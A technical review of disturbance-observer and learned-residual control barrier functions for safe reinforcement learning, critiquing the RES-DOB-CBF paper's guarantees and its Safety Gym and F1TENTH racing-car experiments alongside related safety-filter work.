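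Wang and Xu, in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023), give two solutions. One builds a sequence of barrier functions, each with an allowance for the estimation error. The other uses an extended observer that estimates both the disturbance and its derivatives. The extended observer led to less conservative control in their simulations, but the designer has to know bounds on more of the disturbance's derivatives.

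For the simpler case, they fold the estimation error e into the barrier and keep

ch(x) − ½‖e‖² ≥ 0

where c is a positive constant. This ensures that h is at least ‖e‖²/(2c), so the region open to the robot grows as the estimate improves. Their method requires known limits on the size of the disturbance and its rate of change. If the limit on the rate is unknown, a modified filter still provides input-to-state safety. On the other hand, Wang and Xu consider only outside disturbances that enter through a known function, and treat the rest of the model as exact.

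Several later designs make different assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance changes. Rehman and colleagues estimate a separate disturbance for each equation in a chain, such as one for position and one for speed, so their method covers both the belt and the wind. *Robust Safety Critical Control Under Multiple State and Input Constraints* (2025) uses an observer that requires the disturbance's first and second derivatives to be continuous and bounded. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) assumes the disturbance varies slowly and makes the estimate a parameter of the barrier, so the safe set can change with the disturbance.

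*Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* criticises this whole approach, arguing that wind gusts typically have no derivative and that designers rarely know the required limits. The criticism is strongest for the conveyor-belt case, where the derivative appears in the condition itself. The methods of Zhao and colleagues and Alan and colleagues don't need a derivative, but they need a limit on how fast the disturbance changes, and an instantaneous gust exceeds any such limit. As in the cart example, exceeding the limit briefly may do little harm if the observer is fast.

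### When the disturbance depends on the command

Errors in the motor model are a particular problem for RL because an exploring policy can change its commands abruptly. Suppose the cart moves at 1.5 times the commanded speed. While it reverses at a commanded 1 m/s, the disturbance is 0.5 m/s away from the wall, and the observer estimates it correctly. If the policy then commands full speed ahead when the cart is 5 cm from the wall, the filter still uses the old estimate and allows a command of about 0.53 m/s, which moves the cart forward at about 0.8 m/s.

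The cart advances 8 mm between updates if the filter updates the command every 10 ms, but 8 cm if it updates every 100 ms, which takes the cart over the line. Without an observer, the filter would have allowed only 0.05 m/s, and the wrong gain would have been harmless.

Das and Burdick (2024), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, point out that earlier observer-based barriers do not allow for errors that depend on the command. Their estimator does, and it also handles disturbances that act one derivative before the motors, although the filter must then solve a second-order cone program. The filter needs a known limit on the error's rate of change but not on its size. They tested the method on a physical tracked robot driving on slopes, which is stronger evidence than simulation alone. But an error that depends on the command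 changes as fast as the command does, so a policy that explores with random jumps could break their assumption about the rate of change too. Limiting how fast the commands may change would help, but it would also restrict exploration somewhat.

### No warning of what lies ahead

An observer can detect a disturbance only after it has started to affect the robot's motion. Suppose a cart can brake at 4 m/s² on most of a floor, but at only 2 m/s² on a slippery patch that covers the last metre before a wall. A filter designed for 4 m/s² lets the cart enter the patch at up to 2.8 m/s. The observer detects the weaker braking within a few hundredths of a second, but at that speed the cart needs 2 m to stop and has only 1 m.

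A residual model fitted to data from an earlier, slower pass over the patch could have predicted the weaker braking in time. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns the unknown parts of the barrier condition while the robot runs, by fitting a weighted sum of functions the designer chose in advance. The review describes this method as a practical compromise between Gaussian processes and observers.

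## Combining a learned model with an observer

Kalaria and colleagues combine a residual model with a disturbance observer in one filter, RES-DOB-CBF. The residual model, a neural network, learns the lasting errors in the nominal model, such as a skid that happens on every fast turn. The observer estimates whatever the network misses, such as a gust of wind, which the network can't follow. An observer alone would have to detect the same skid afresh on every turn.

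### Dividing the disturbance

Write r_f(x) + r_g(x)u for the network's prediction of the nominal model's error. The filter then works with the improved model

dx/dt = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + r_f(x) + r_g(x)u

The observer's predictor runs this model too. Any gap between the predicted and measured motion therefore comes from errors that the network has missed, and the observer's estimate d̂ covers only those. For a constraint of relative degree one, the filter requires

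h_x·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + r_f(x) + r_g(x)u + d̂) ≥ −βh(x)

The bracket is the best available estimate of how the state is changing.

Suppose a push of 0.25 m/s acts on the cart and the network predicts 0.20 m/s. The observer adds about 0.05 m/s, which brings the total to about 0.25 m/s. If the network instead predicts 0.40 m/s, the observer adds about −0.15 m/s, and the total is still about 0.25 m/s. The network's errors therefore do little harm as long as the observer tracks them accurately.

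### An earlier version for vibrating machines

The way the work is divided between the learned model and the observer comes from research on vibration. In *Disturbance Rejection-Guarded Learning for Vibration Suppression of Two-Inertia Systems* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied machines in which a motor moves a load through a flexible coupling, which tends to make the load swing back and forth. Qin Lin co-wrote both papers.

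Zhang and colleagues start with an *extended state observer*, which treats the disturbance as one more state variable and estimates it along with the position and velocity. They call the ordinary observer memoryless because it sends each estimate to the controller and then discards it. They instead keep the estimates and use them to train a regression model, which predicts the disturbance from the estimated state and the command. The observer then estimates the rest of the disturbance.

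They first simulated two 1 kg masses joined by a spring. The controller pushes one mass to position the other, the load. They compared three observers: one with no model of the spring, one with the correct model, and a learning observer that started with no model. After 110 seconds of practice on a smooth back-and-forth motion, the target jumped to a new position. The load settled in about 12 seconds with either the correct model or the learned one, and in 16 seconds with no model. The learning observer also performed best when an outside force acted on the load.

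To match the learning observer, the other two needed three times the *bandwidth*, which sets how fast an observer reacts. Higher bandwidth also amplifies sensor noise. In the version without a model, the gain that turns a position error into a disturbance estimate is the fifth power of the bandwidth, so tripling the bandwidth multiplies that gain by 243. If a learned model can estimate part of the disturbance, the observer can run at a lower gain. The simulation didn't show smoother commands, though. At equal bandwidth, the learning observer's commands fluctuated more than the others', which Zhang and colleagues attribute to sensor noise and their training method.

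They repeated the comparison on a laboratory rig with two discs on a flexible vertical shaft. A motor drives the lower disc, and the controller has to position the upper one. Here the learning observer gave the least overshoot and the shortest settling time, better even than an observer whose model came from measurements of the rig.

The rig is good evidence that the two parts can work together on real hardware, but going from there to safe exploration is a large step. The outside force in the simulation took 20 seconds per cycle, which is slow compared with a gust. The controller also cancels the estimated disturbance with an opposite command, whereas a barrier filter uses the estimate only to check whether proposed actions are safe. Overshoot is also more serious for a robot near an obstacle, because it can cause a collision, whereas a load that overshoots its target can swing back. Kalaria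 and colleagues add a nonlinear robot model, safety constraints and reinforcement learning.

### What the network adds to the observer

Kalaria and colleagues argue that an observer may converge slowly if it has to estimate both a large model error and wind. This makes sense for the extended state observer because its error shrinks by a roughly fixed proportion per unit of time, so getting from 1 to 0.01 takes about twice as long as getting from 0.1 to 0.01. But RES-DOB-CBF uses the observer of Cheng and colleagues, which estimates 99% of a constant disturbance of any size in one 10 ms period, so a network can hardly make it converge faster.

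Adding a learned model to an observer can reduce the error that remains while the disturbance is changing. In the cart example from the previous section, the push could change by up to 0.65 m/s each second. Of this, 0.15 came from the cart moving between places with different pushes, and 0.5 came from changes over time. If a network learned 80% of the part caused by the cart's movement, the total would fall only to 0.53, because a function of the state can't represent changes over time.

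The gain is much larger for errors that depend on the command. The earlier cart, for example, moves at 1.5 times the commanded speed. It is 5 cm from the wall and reversing at a commanded 1 m/s when the policy suddenly outputs full speed ahead. With an observer alone, the filter let it move forward at about 0.8 m/s.

Now suppose a network has learned most of the speed error and predicts 1.4 times the commanded speed. While the cart reverses, the observer only has to estimate the remaining 0.1 m/s. When the policy switches direction, the filter immediately applies the learned factor of 1.4 to the new command. With the same margin as before, it allows a command of about 0.09 m/s, and the cart moves at about 0.14 m/s. If the filter updated the command only every 100 ms, the cart would advance 1.4 cm before the next update, instead of 8 cm, and would not cross the line.

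The barrier condition still uses the model only at the robot's present state, so the network doesn't help the filter look ahead. On the floor with a slippery last metre, a trained network might predict the weaker braking correctly, but the filter would use that prediction only once the cart had reached the slippery patch. A backup barrier could use the prediction sooner because it simulates the whole emergency stop. RES-DOB-CBF doesn't include one, so unless the designer builds the weaker braking into h, the policy has to learn to slow down in time.

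### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm takes six inputs: an initial policy, the nominal model, the number of episodes, the number of steps per episode, the number of policy updates per step, and the observer's estimation error bound γ. Each step then runs as follows, with the paper's line numbers:

- **Line 3.** The policy reads the state and proposes an action u_RL.
- **Line 4.** The observer updates its estimate d̂.
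- **Line 5.** The filter solves the quadratic program and returns u_safe. The listing gives u_RL, γ and d̂ as its inputs.
- **Line 6.** The robot executes u_safe.
- **Line 7.** The residual network adjusts its weights.
- **Line 8.** The algorithm stores the state, u_safe, the next state and the reward in a replay buffer.
- **Lines 9–12.** The algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the policy.

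Line 7 adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring its prediction closer to the measured residual. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their regression model on the observer's estimates. Training on the measured residual avoids the observer's delay, but it requires measuring every state variable and brings back the noise problem of short time steps.

The measured motion also includes the effect of the wind. If the learning rate is low, the effect of a wind that keeps changing direction averages out in the network's weights. If the learning rate is high, the network adapts to each gust but always lags behind it, so the observer has to correct for both the wind and the network's error.

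The order of the lines creates a small mismatch. The observer next estimates the network's error with its old weights, but the filter adds this estimate to a prediction made with the new ones. If an update changes the predicted push by 0.05 m/s, the total is wrong by 0.05 m/s for one 10 ms period, which moves the cart half a millimetre. This is harmless for small updates, but it is a reason not to let the network change abruptly while the robot is close to an obstacle.

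### A wind that turns five times a second

In the simulated tests, the wind has a constant strength and a direction that turns at a rate given as 5 Hz, or five full turns a second. Kalaria and colleagues don't state how often the observer updates, so assume a period of 10 ms, as in the cart examples. The wind then turns 18 degrees between updates. Turning a force by 18 degrees changes it by

2 sin(9°) ≈ 0.31

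or 31% of its strength. For the Car robot's wind of 2.5 m/s², this is a change of about 0.78 m/s² every 10 ms.

The observer's estimate is close to the average wind over the period that has just ended, and the filter uses it throughout the next one. The estimate is therefore about 9 degrees behind the wind when it first appears and 27 degrees behind when it is replaced. Over that time, the error grows from 16% to 47% of the wind's strength, or from about 0.4 to 1.2 m/s², so the observer always removes more than half of the wind. With a period of 1 ms, the error would stay below 5%, but the observer would be much more sensitive to sensor noise.

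The theoretical bound is much worse. For the two velocity components that the wind affects, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives about 2.3 m/s² at 10 ms, almost the full strength of the wind. A filter that subtracted this as a margin would be nearly as cautious as a worst-case filter. Kalaria and colleagues cite the simpler bound of Cheng and colleagues, which doesn't cover a changing wind.

However, a wind that turns this fast is less dangerous than its strength suggests, because it reverses every tenth of a second and its effects mostly cancel out. It moves a freely rolling robot around a circle with a radius of 2.5 mm (the strength divided by the square of the turning rate, which is 31.4 radians per second). For the Point robot, whose wind is a tenth as strong, the radius is 0.25 mm.

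Hertz is an unusual unit for an angular rate, and the intended figure may have been 5 radians per second. The Car's circle would then have a radius of 10 cm, but the wind would turn only about 3 degrees between updates, which an observer can follow easily. If the rate really is in hertz, the wind is hard to track but barely moves the robot. The test is therefore milder than it first appears on either reading.

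### The missing margin

The proof for DOB-CBF depends on a margin for the observer's error. Kalaria and colleagues leave this margin out of their printed robust barrier condition and add the estimate d̂ as if it were exact, yet they write that the condition yields "provably safe control actions in the presence of uncertainty". Their algorithm also lists γ as an input and passes it to the filter, but no term in the filter's printed condition uses it.

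Without the margin, the guarantee weakens to input-to-state safety. If the remaining error can lower h by up to E per second, the robot stays in the larger set h ≥ −E/β. For the cart with β = 1 per second, the error is at most 0.018 m/s, so the cart could end up to 1.8 cm past the line.

The Safety Gym robots have less reason for comfort. Their distance from an obstacle has relative degree two, so E is an acceleration, and applying the same argument twice gives

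h ≥ −E/(β_1β_2)

An error of 0.5 m/s² could take a robot 50 cm into the danger area if both constants are 1 per second, or about 6 cm if both are 3 per second. These are worst cases, in which the error always points towards the obstacle. An error that changes direction with the wind would take the robot much less far.

The omission may be a misprint. The paper's formula for the distance to an obstacle also leaves out the radii of the robot and the obstacle, which the preceding expression includes. Under the paper's own definitions, its equation for the predictor adds the network's prediction twice. If the code did the same, then with a push of 0.25 m/s and a network prediction of 0.20 m/s, the observer would settle at about −0.15 m/s, and the filter would allow for a push of only 0.05 m/s. The filter performed well in the experiments, so the code probably differs from the printed equations.

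Putting the margin back would still not complete the proof. The observer's bound requires a limit on how fast the remaining disturbance can change. That remainder is now the true disturbance minus the output of a network that changes at every step, so nobody can give a useful limit in advance without restricting the network, for example by capping its output and slope. If the network's r_g is wrong, the remainder also jumps whenever the command jumps.

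The safety guarantee also requires h to be a valid barrier for motors of limited strength and every moving obstacle to keep a constant velocity, as the filter assumes. The observer tracks only the robot's own state, so it can't correct the filter if an obstacle turns. "Provably safe" is therefore too strong for RES-DOB-CBF, though the filter may still be safer in practice than the alternatives.

### A replay buffer for an on-policy learner

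The policy updates raise a separate problem. Lines 8 to 12 are nearly identical to the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, who trained with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method. But Kalaria and colleagues ran their experiments with PPO-Lagrangian, which is on-policy and normally throws away each batch of experience after updating the policy.

The text repeats that the buffer holds the filtered action rather than the proposed one but doesn't explain how this works with PPO, whose updates can become erratic when it learns from filtered actions.

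This could affect the comparison between filters. If the experiments trained PPO on filtered actions, learning would suffer most with the filters that make the largest corrections. An inaccurate filter that intervenes needlessly would then reduce reward both by restricting the robot and by disrupting learning. This problem wouldn't arise if the experiments stored the proposed actions.

The points about the missing margin and the replay buffer apply to the October 2024 preprint. A year later, Kalaria and colleagues published a seven-page version at IROS, a large robotics conference, and that version may differ.

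### Safety Gym and its successor

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym with three robots. Point moves in a plane and has one motor for turning and another for driving. Car is the two-wheeled robot from the first section, and Doggo walks on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked position. In Button, it touches whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a marked position. After each success, the simulator picks a new target.

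Each task has three levels. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, and the other two contain these dangers:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't. Vases are small objects that the robot mustn't touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects.

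The standard sensors include a simulated lidar, which detects nearby objects in each direction, but a barrier filter needs more information. The condition that Kalaria and colleagues use includes the position and radius of each obstacle, and the velocity of any that move. Comparing a learner that has a filter with one that doesn't therefore partly measures the benefit of being given this information instead of having to infer it from sensors.

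Ray and colleagues also warn that methods that replace an action with the nearest safe one can be sensitive to how the simulator defines commands. Point has separate commands for speed and turning, so a filter can slow the robot without turning it by changing one number. With Car, the filter has to change both wheel commands together. The nearest safe action may therefore be a different manoeuvre for each robot.

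Safety Gym has since become outdated because it connects to the MuJoCo physics simulator through mujoco-py, which has had no updates or support since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces Safety Gym with a version that connects to MuJoCo directly. It adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant", more tasks, more realistic camera input and environments with several agents. It also includes a library of 16 learning algorithms and reports their results in 54 environments.

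The RES-DOB-CBF experiments used a modified version of the original Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots because both oscillated too much while running. A simple model of a rolling robot omits these oscillations, so they may have added to the disturbance that the filters had to handle in the RES-DOB-CBF experiments.

### Five ways to train the same robot

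Kalaria and colleagues tested Point and Car on all three tasks at levels 1 and 2, for a total of 12 combinations. They gave the nominal models 50% errors and added the turning wind, at 0.25 m/s² for Point and 2.5 m/s² for Car. They don't say which constants were wrong or in which direction, although both matter. Overestimating the strength of the brakes is dangerous, while underestimating it mostly makes the filter cautious.

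All five methods trained their policies with PPO-Lagrangian. The last column summarises how Kalaria and colleagues describe the reward curves for Point.

| Method | What corrects the filter's model | Reward on the Point tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | Negative; no useful policy |
| Plain CBF filter | Nothing | Better, but not an efficient policy |
| RES-CBF | Residual model | Better than the plain filter |
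| DOB-CBF | Observer | Better than the plain filter |
| RES-DOB-CBF | Residual model and observer | Highest in all six tasks |

RES-DOB-CBF also earned the highest reward on the five Car tasks for which the paper shows results. The abstract claims better results on all six tasks for both robots, but the paper shows no Car results for Push2, so the evidence covers 11 of the 12 robot-task combinations.

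The results are training curves, with no table of final rewards and no statement of how many times each run was repeated, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. The consistent ranking is still some evidence of one. If RES-DOB-CBF were only as good as the next-best method and each task were a coin toss, it would come out ahead in all 11 about once in 2,000 attempts. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a systematic cause such as more careful tuning of the new method.

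The ranking reflects reward much more than safety. The cost limit lets a robot violate the constraints in 25 of the 2,000 steps in an episode, and PPO-Lagrangian does little to reduce violations from 25 steps to none. A method meant to enforce hard constraints should have a limit of zero.

The common limit also makes the finished policies hard to distinguish on safety, because the learning algorithm steers all five towards the same cost. The filters should differ more in the violations that occur during training. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring these by the average cost over all of training, which counts every unsafe step. Kalaria and colleagues do not report this figure for the simulated tasks, although it would be the most direct measure of safe exploration.

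It is also unclear why the combination does better than either part alone. The intended explanation is that the network handles the model error and the observer handles the wind. But if the wind really turns five times a second, it moves the robots by a few millimetres at most, so it can't often carry them into a hazard. The observer may help mainly by compensating for model errors that the network hasn't learned yet, especially early in training and during skids. Every simulated test included both the model error and the wind. Runs with only one of them would show which explanation is right.

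Kalaria and colleagues also didn't vary sensor noise separately. A filter that performs best with clean readings could lose its lead with noisy ones, or extend it if the bandwidth finding from the vibration experiments carries over and a trained network lets the observer run at a lower gain. Repeating the 12 tasks at several noise levels, with the observer's period tuned separately for each filter, would show which happens.

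## Tests on physical racing cars

Kalaria and colleagues chose the wind and the model errors in their Safety Gym tests, whereas a physical car has errors that nobody chose. For their hardware test they used an F1TENTH, a racing car about one-tenth the size of a Formula One car. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical one: a laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects, an onboard computer runs the driving software, one motor drives the car and another steers the front wheels. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025), a survey of work with these cars, recommends them as a cheap, modular testbed and also uses their newer name, RoboRacer.

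### What tyres do to a simple model

A common simple model treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels always roll in the direction they point. If the car has speed v, steering angle δ and a distance L between its axles, the model predicts a turning rate of

v tan δ / L

For the car to turn that fast, its tyres have to supply a sideways acceleration of v² tan δ / L. L is about 0.33 m for an F1TENTH, and the car that Evans and colleagues used can steer by up to 0.4 radians. At full steering, the predicted turn requires 5.1 m/s² at a speed of 2 m/s and 20.5 m/s² at 4 m/s.

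*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* gives friction coefficients of about 1.01 for one set of F1TENTH tyres and 0.75 for a more slippery plastic set, which limit acceleration to about 9.9 and 7.4 m/s² respectively. Either set can hold the car on the model's predicted path at 2 m/s, but at 4 m/s the car slides wide of the path that a filter using that model would have checked.

Braking distance also depends on tyre grip. The cars in that study exceeded 6.5 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes at least 2.1 m on the grippy tyres and 2.9 m on the slippery ones. The study's strongest conventional controller averaged 10.5 s per lap on the grippy tyres and 13.5 s on the slippery ones, where its lap times varied more than five times as much.

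*MAP2* (2026) measured tyre behaviour by driving a physical F1TENTH car at a nearly constant speed while steering gradually more sharply, then fitting a standard tyre formula to the measured accelerations. However, grip changes during a race, and *LLA-MPC* (2025), a simulation study, lists tyre wear, heat, rubber left on the track and the weather as causes. Kalaria's master's thesis, *Safe, Robust and Adaptive Model-based Learning for Agile Robots* (2024), uses racing as its test case because the car has to adapt to such changes quickly while staying safe and running its controller at a high rate.

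Overestimating grip can do more harm than underestimating it. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (2026) tests small physical cars with bare rubber tyres and with the same tyres covered in a smooth film. When the controller used data from the bare tyres to drive on the covered ones, its median tracking error was 3.0 cm, 1.5 cm more than with data from the covered tyres. When it used data from the covered tyres to drive on the bare ones, the error was 0.7 cm.

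### Ten minutes of training around one hazard

In the physical test of RES-DOB-CBF, the car had to drive back and forth between two points in a square arena with sides of 4.2 m. A circular hazard with a radius of 0.8 m lay in the middle, leaving 1.3 m between its edge and each wall at the narrowest point. The filter had one constraint for the hazard and one for each of the four walls.

The car's battery didn't last long enough to train a policy from scratch, so Kalaria and colleagues first trained one in a simulator built with the Unity game engine. The simulated arena had the same dimensions as the real one, but the policy only had to reach the two points without hitting the walls. They then transferred the policy to the car and trained it for ten more minutes with each method. In this stage, the car also had to avoid the hazard and keep its trips short. The learning algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian,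 had a target of zero violations, instead of the 25 unsafe steps per episode allowed in Safety Gym.

They argue that because the simulator stage leaves out collision avoidance, it doesn't weaken the test. It did leave out the hazard, but the policy had already practised avoiding the walls there. The hazard was a fair test, and perhaps a demanding one, because if it lay directly between the two points, the policy probably began physical training with a habit of driving straight through it.

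The table gives the average trip time between the two points and the average number of time steps per trip in which the car violated a constraint.

| Method | Trip time (s) | Violating steps per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.42 | 146.1 |
| RES-CBF (residual model) | 3.42 | 7.33 |
| DOB-CBF (observer) | 3.47 | 2.60 |
| RES-DOB-CBF (both) | 3.37 | 2.07 |

The trip times cover the last five minutes of training. The paper doesn't say whether the violation counts cover the same period.

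All three filters reduced violations by about 95% or more, and the cars that used them finished their trips about two seconds sooner. These cars were probably faster because they could practise driving around the hazard from the start, while the unfiltered car had to discover it through penalties.

It is less clear how much the corrections to the model contributed. The table has no row for a plain CBF filter, although Kalaria and colleagues included one in the simulated tests. The drop from 146.1 to 7.33 therefore combines the effects of the filter and the residual model.

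Among the corrected filters, replacing the residual model (RES-CBF) with an observer reduced violations from 7.33 to 2.60 steps per trip, and using both reduced them to 2.07. The observer alone achieved about 90% of the combined method's improvement over RES-CBF. This fits the theory, since an observer works almost immediately, while a network has to learn the errors in the car's dynamic model within ten minutes. That explanation is weaker if the counts leave out the first five minutes, when the network had trained least.

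Adding the residual model to the observer made much less difference, reducing violations by 0.53 steps and travel time by 0.1 seconds per trip. At these speeds, each car could make almost 90 trips in five minutes, and the two methods would differ by fewer than 50 violating steps in total. The unfiltered car averaged 146 violating steps per trip, so one trip that bad could account for the whole difference.

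Kalaria and colleagues do not report the spread of their results or how many times they repeated each run. The last differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, a fresher battery or more worn tyres. *Race to Recovery* (2026) handles this problem more carefully, repeating its experiment 30 times to measure how much the outcome varies. In that experiment, a physical F1TENTH car with slippery 3D-printed tyre covers has to regain control after a skid.

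None of the filters enforced a hard constraint. Even at 2.07 violating steps per trip, the best car would spend more than 180 time steps outside the safe set in five minutes. Possible causes are the lack of a margin for the observer's error, errors in the car's estimate of its own position, and turns that the filter commanded but the tyres couldn't produce.

The hazard was probably a marked area, because the unfiltered car spent a long time violating the constraints and a solid obstacle would have ended many of the trips. If so, the violations would have done no damage.

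The car also drove back and forth between two points instead of racing. Even if the points were in opposite corners, the shortest route around the hazard would be about 6.2 m, so the car probably averaged less than 2 m/s. The trial shows that the method can run on a real car and that filters can prevent most violations during a short period of learning. It doesn't test the filter at speeds where the tyres slide for much of the lap.

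### A supervisor that steers back to the centre line

Evans and colleagues had already trained a policy on a physical F1TENTH car without first training it in a simulator. The car drove around a track at a constant 2 m/s, and the policy used 20 laser distance readings to choose only the steering angle. A supervisor checked each choice using a *viability kernel*, a stored list of positions and headings from which the car can always stay on the track.

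The kernel is a control invariant set computed on a grid with 40 squares per metre and 41 headings. The computation starts with every combination of position and heading on the drivable track. It then removes each combination from which all nine steering angles lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more need to be removed.

During training, the supervisor uses the chosen steering angle to predict the car's state at the next step, a tenth of a second later. If that state isn't in the kernel, the supervisor overrides the policy with a simple controller that steers towards the centre of the track. The policy then receives a penalty of 1, which is the only reward signal, and the episode ends. Because the speed is fixed, a policy that never triggers an override also completes its laps.

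The policy started with random weights and drove two laps, which took about 800 steps, or 80 seconds of driving. The whole process took around ten minutes because the car stopped every 20 steps to update the policy. By the end, the policy rarely needed the supervisor, and the car never crashed.

Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the physical training track, the supervised policy completed a lap in 32.5 s and the simulator-trained policy in 35.5 s. The supervised policy swerved less, so its path was also shorter, at 61.6 m compared with 65.7 m. On a smaller track that was new to both policies, at 1.5 m/s, their paths were 17.3 m and 18.8 m respectively.

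They conclude that training on the car bypasses the gap between simulation and reality. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because when they tested both policies in the simulator, the supervised policy also took a shorter path, by 5.2 m on the training track. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the supervisor and the simpler reward, which the other policy lacked, rather than from learning on a real car.

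The safety record also needs qualification. The kernel proves that a safe steering angle exists, but the supervisor applies the centre-line controller's angle without checking that it is safe. The supervisor's model also resets tyre slip to zero before each prediction, and its check has no margin for disturbances. At 2 m/s this does little harm, since the tyres have enough grip for even the sharpest turn the model predicts. Evans and colleagues leave high-speed racing and speed control to future work.

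*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* removes the speed limit but uses a much looser filter. Its policy also learns on a physical F1TENTH car. The policy adjusts a conventional controller's commands by up to 0.15 radians of steering and between −0.5 and 2 m/s of speed. The conventional controller takes over completely if the car crosses the track boundary or its heading deviates too far from the racing line. The allowed deviation increases after each successful lap and decreases after each boundary violation.

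Crossing the track boundary is one of the filter's triggers, so this method needs room beyond the track for the car to recover. After 20 to 33 minutes of training, the best lap took 9.26 s, compared with 10.41 s for the conventional controller alone. But the learned policy still cut corners. Before completing 20 clean laps, it left the track up to twice per run on one layout and up to five times on another, while the conventional controller never did. The paper suggests using a model-based safety filter to reduce violations during training.

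### A barrier learned from crashes

One alternative to correcting the equations of motion is to do without them. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) presents such a filter for human drivers, built in the detailed racing simulator Assetto Corsa and not on a physical car. The driver takes the place of the policy, and the filter changes the driver's commands as little as it can.

The filter relies on two learned quantities. The first, V(x), is the smallest distance to the track edge or another car that would occur from now on if the car were driven as safely as possible from state x. The second, Q(x, u), is the same distance if the next action is u and the driving after that is as safe as possible. The filter requires

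Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x), with γ between 0 and 1

By definition, Q(x, u) is at most V at the next state. Any action that passes the filter therefore satisfies V(next state) ≥ γV(current state), which is the discrete-time barrier condition with V in place of h. If the safest driving would keep the car at least 1 m from the edge and γ is 0.9, the filter allows only actions after which the car could still stay at least 0.9 m away. The filter checks an action by evaluating a neural network and needs no equations of motion.

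Oh, Lidard, and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people, who drove with it, with a filter that took over only at the last moment, or with no help. The new filter kept failures near zero, significantly fewer than with no help. Its safety advantage over the last-moment filter wasn't statistically significant. It intervened during more of the driving time (30.3% compared with 19.7%), but its average change to the commands was about 40% smaller.

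The barrier is valid only if the network has learned Q correctly, which Oh, Lidard and colleagues support with evidence from driving rather than a proof. They also switched off wind and tyre wear and set the track to its best condition, so the results provide little evidence about how the method handles changing grip.

This filter is even less suited to safe exploration on a physical car, because learning Q requires failures. The training program deliberately drove the simulated car into dangerous states and ran for 12.8 million steps. The physical car in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* collected at most 19,000 steps per battery charge, so it would need more than 670 charges to match that. Although the filter runs without a model, it has to be trained in a simulator.

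In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter in an F1TENTH simulator under the worst disturbance within set limits at every step. They report that the filter avoided collisions in real time on a physical remote-controlled car.

A filter can also keep a car safe but hurt its racing performance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests each filter in 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races. A filter that only avoided danger kept the car safe in 98.2% of races but left it stuck behind slower opponents, with an average of one overtake per race. A filter that also preserved the car's ability to get ahead and stay there was safe in 98.0% of races and averaged 9.6 overtakes. The 95% confidence interval for the second filter's safety rate is 96.9% to 98.7%, and the physical trials are far too short to estimate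 safety rates that precisely.

### Choosing among 10,000 tyre models

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of a barrier under changing tyre properties. The test uses a physical F1TENTH car and 10,000 versions of the car's equations of motion, each with different friction and stiffness values for the front and rear tyres. At every step, the computer picks the version that would best have predicted the car's last few movements. A controller then uses that version to plan 0.8 s ahead, with barrier conditions as constraints.

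This method doesn't have to learn the shape of the error, as a residual network does, because the designer supplies the candidate models. Old measurements drop out of the comparison between models, so the car can adapt quickly when the grip changes. The proof requires that at least one of the models in use doesn't overestimate the real car's safety, and that the filter's optimisation problem has a solution. On the car, the researchers used only the best-fitting model, which leaves no extra margin if that model slightly overestimates safety.

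The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model, the same controller crashed on both types of tyre, even though the researchers had fitted that model to the rubber tyres. They describe the fixed model as too conservative, so a cautious model can still lead to a crash on a narrow track. The demonstrations lasted only a few laps and did not measure crash rates, and the car followed a planned path instead of learning a policy.

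AL-Sunni and colleagues also compared their model-bank filter with a DOB-CBF, but only on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor carried a payload missing from its nominal model and had to fly between obstacles in a wind that suddenly reversed. From 26 random starts, their filter succeeded every time and the DOB-CBF succeeded 62% of the time.

The payload changes how strongly the drone responds to its commands. The bank includes this effect, while the observer treats it as an outside force, so the task exposes a known weakness of observers. Every collision with the DOB-CBF came after the filter found no action that met all its constraints and fell back to passing on the unfiltered command. A backup manoeuvre at that point might have prevented some of these collisions.
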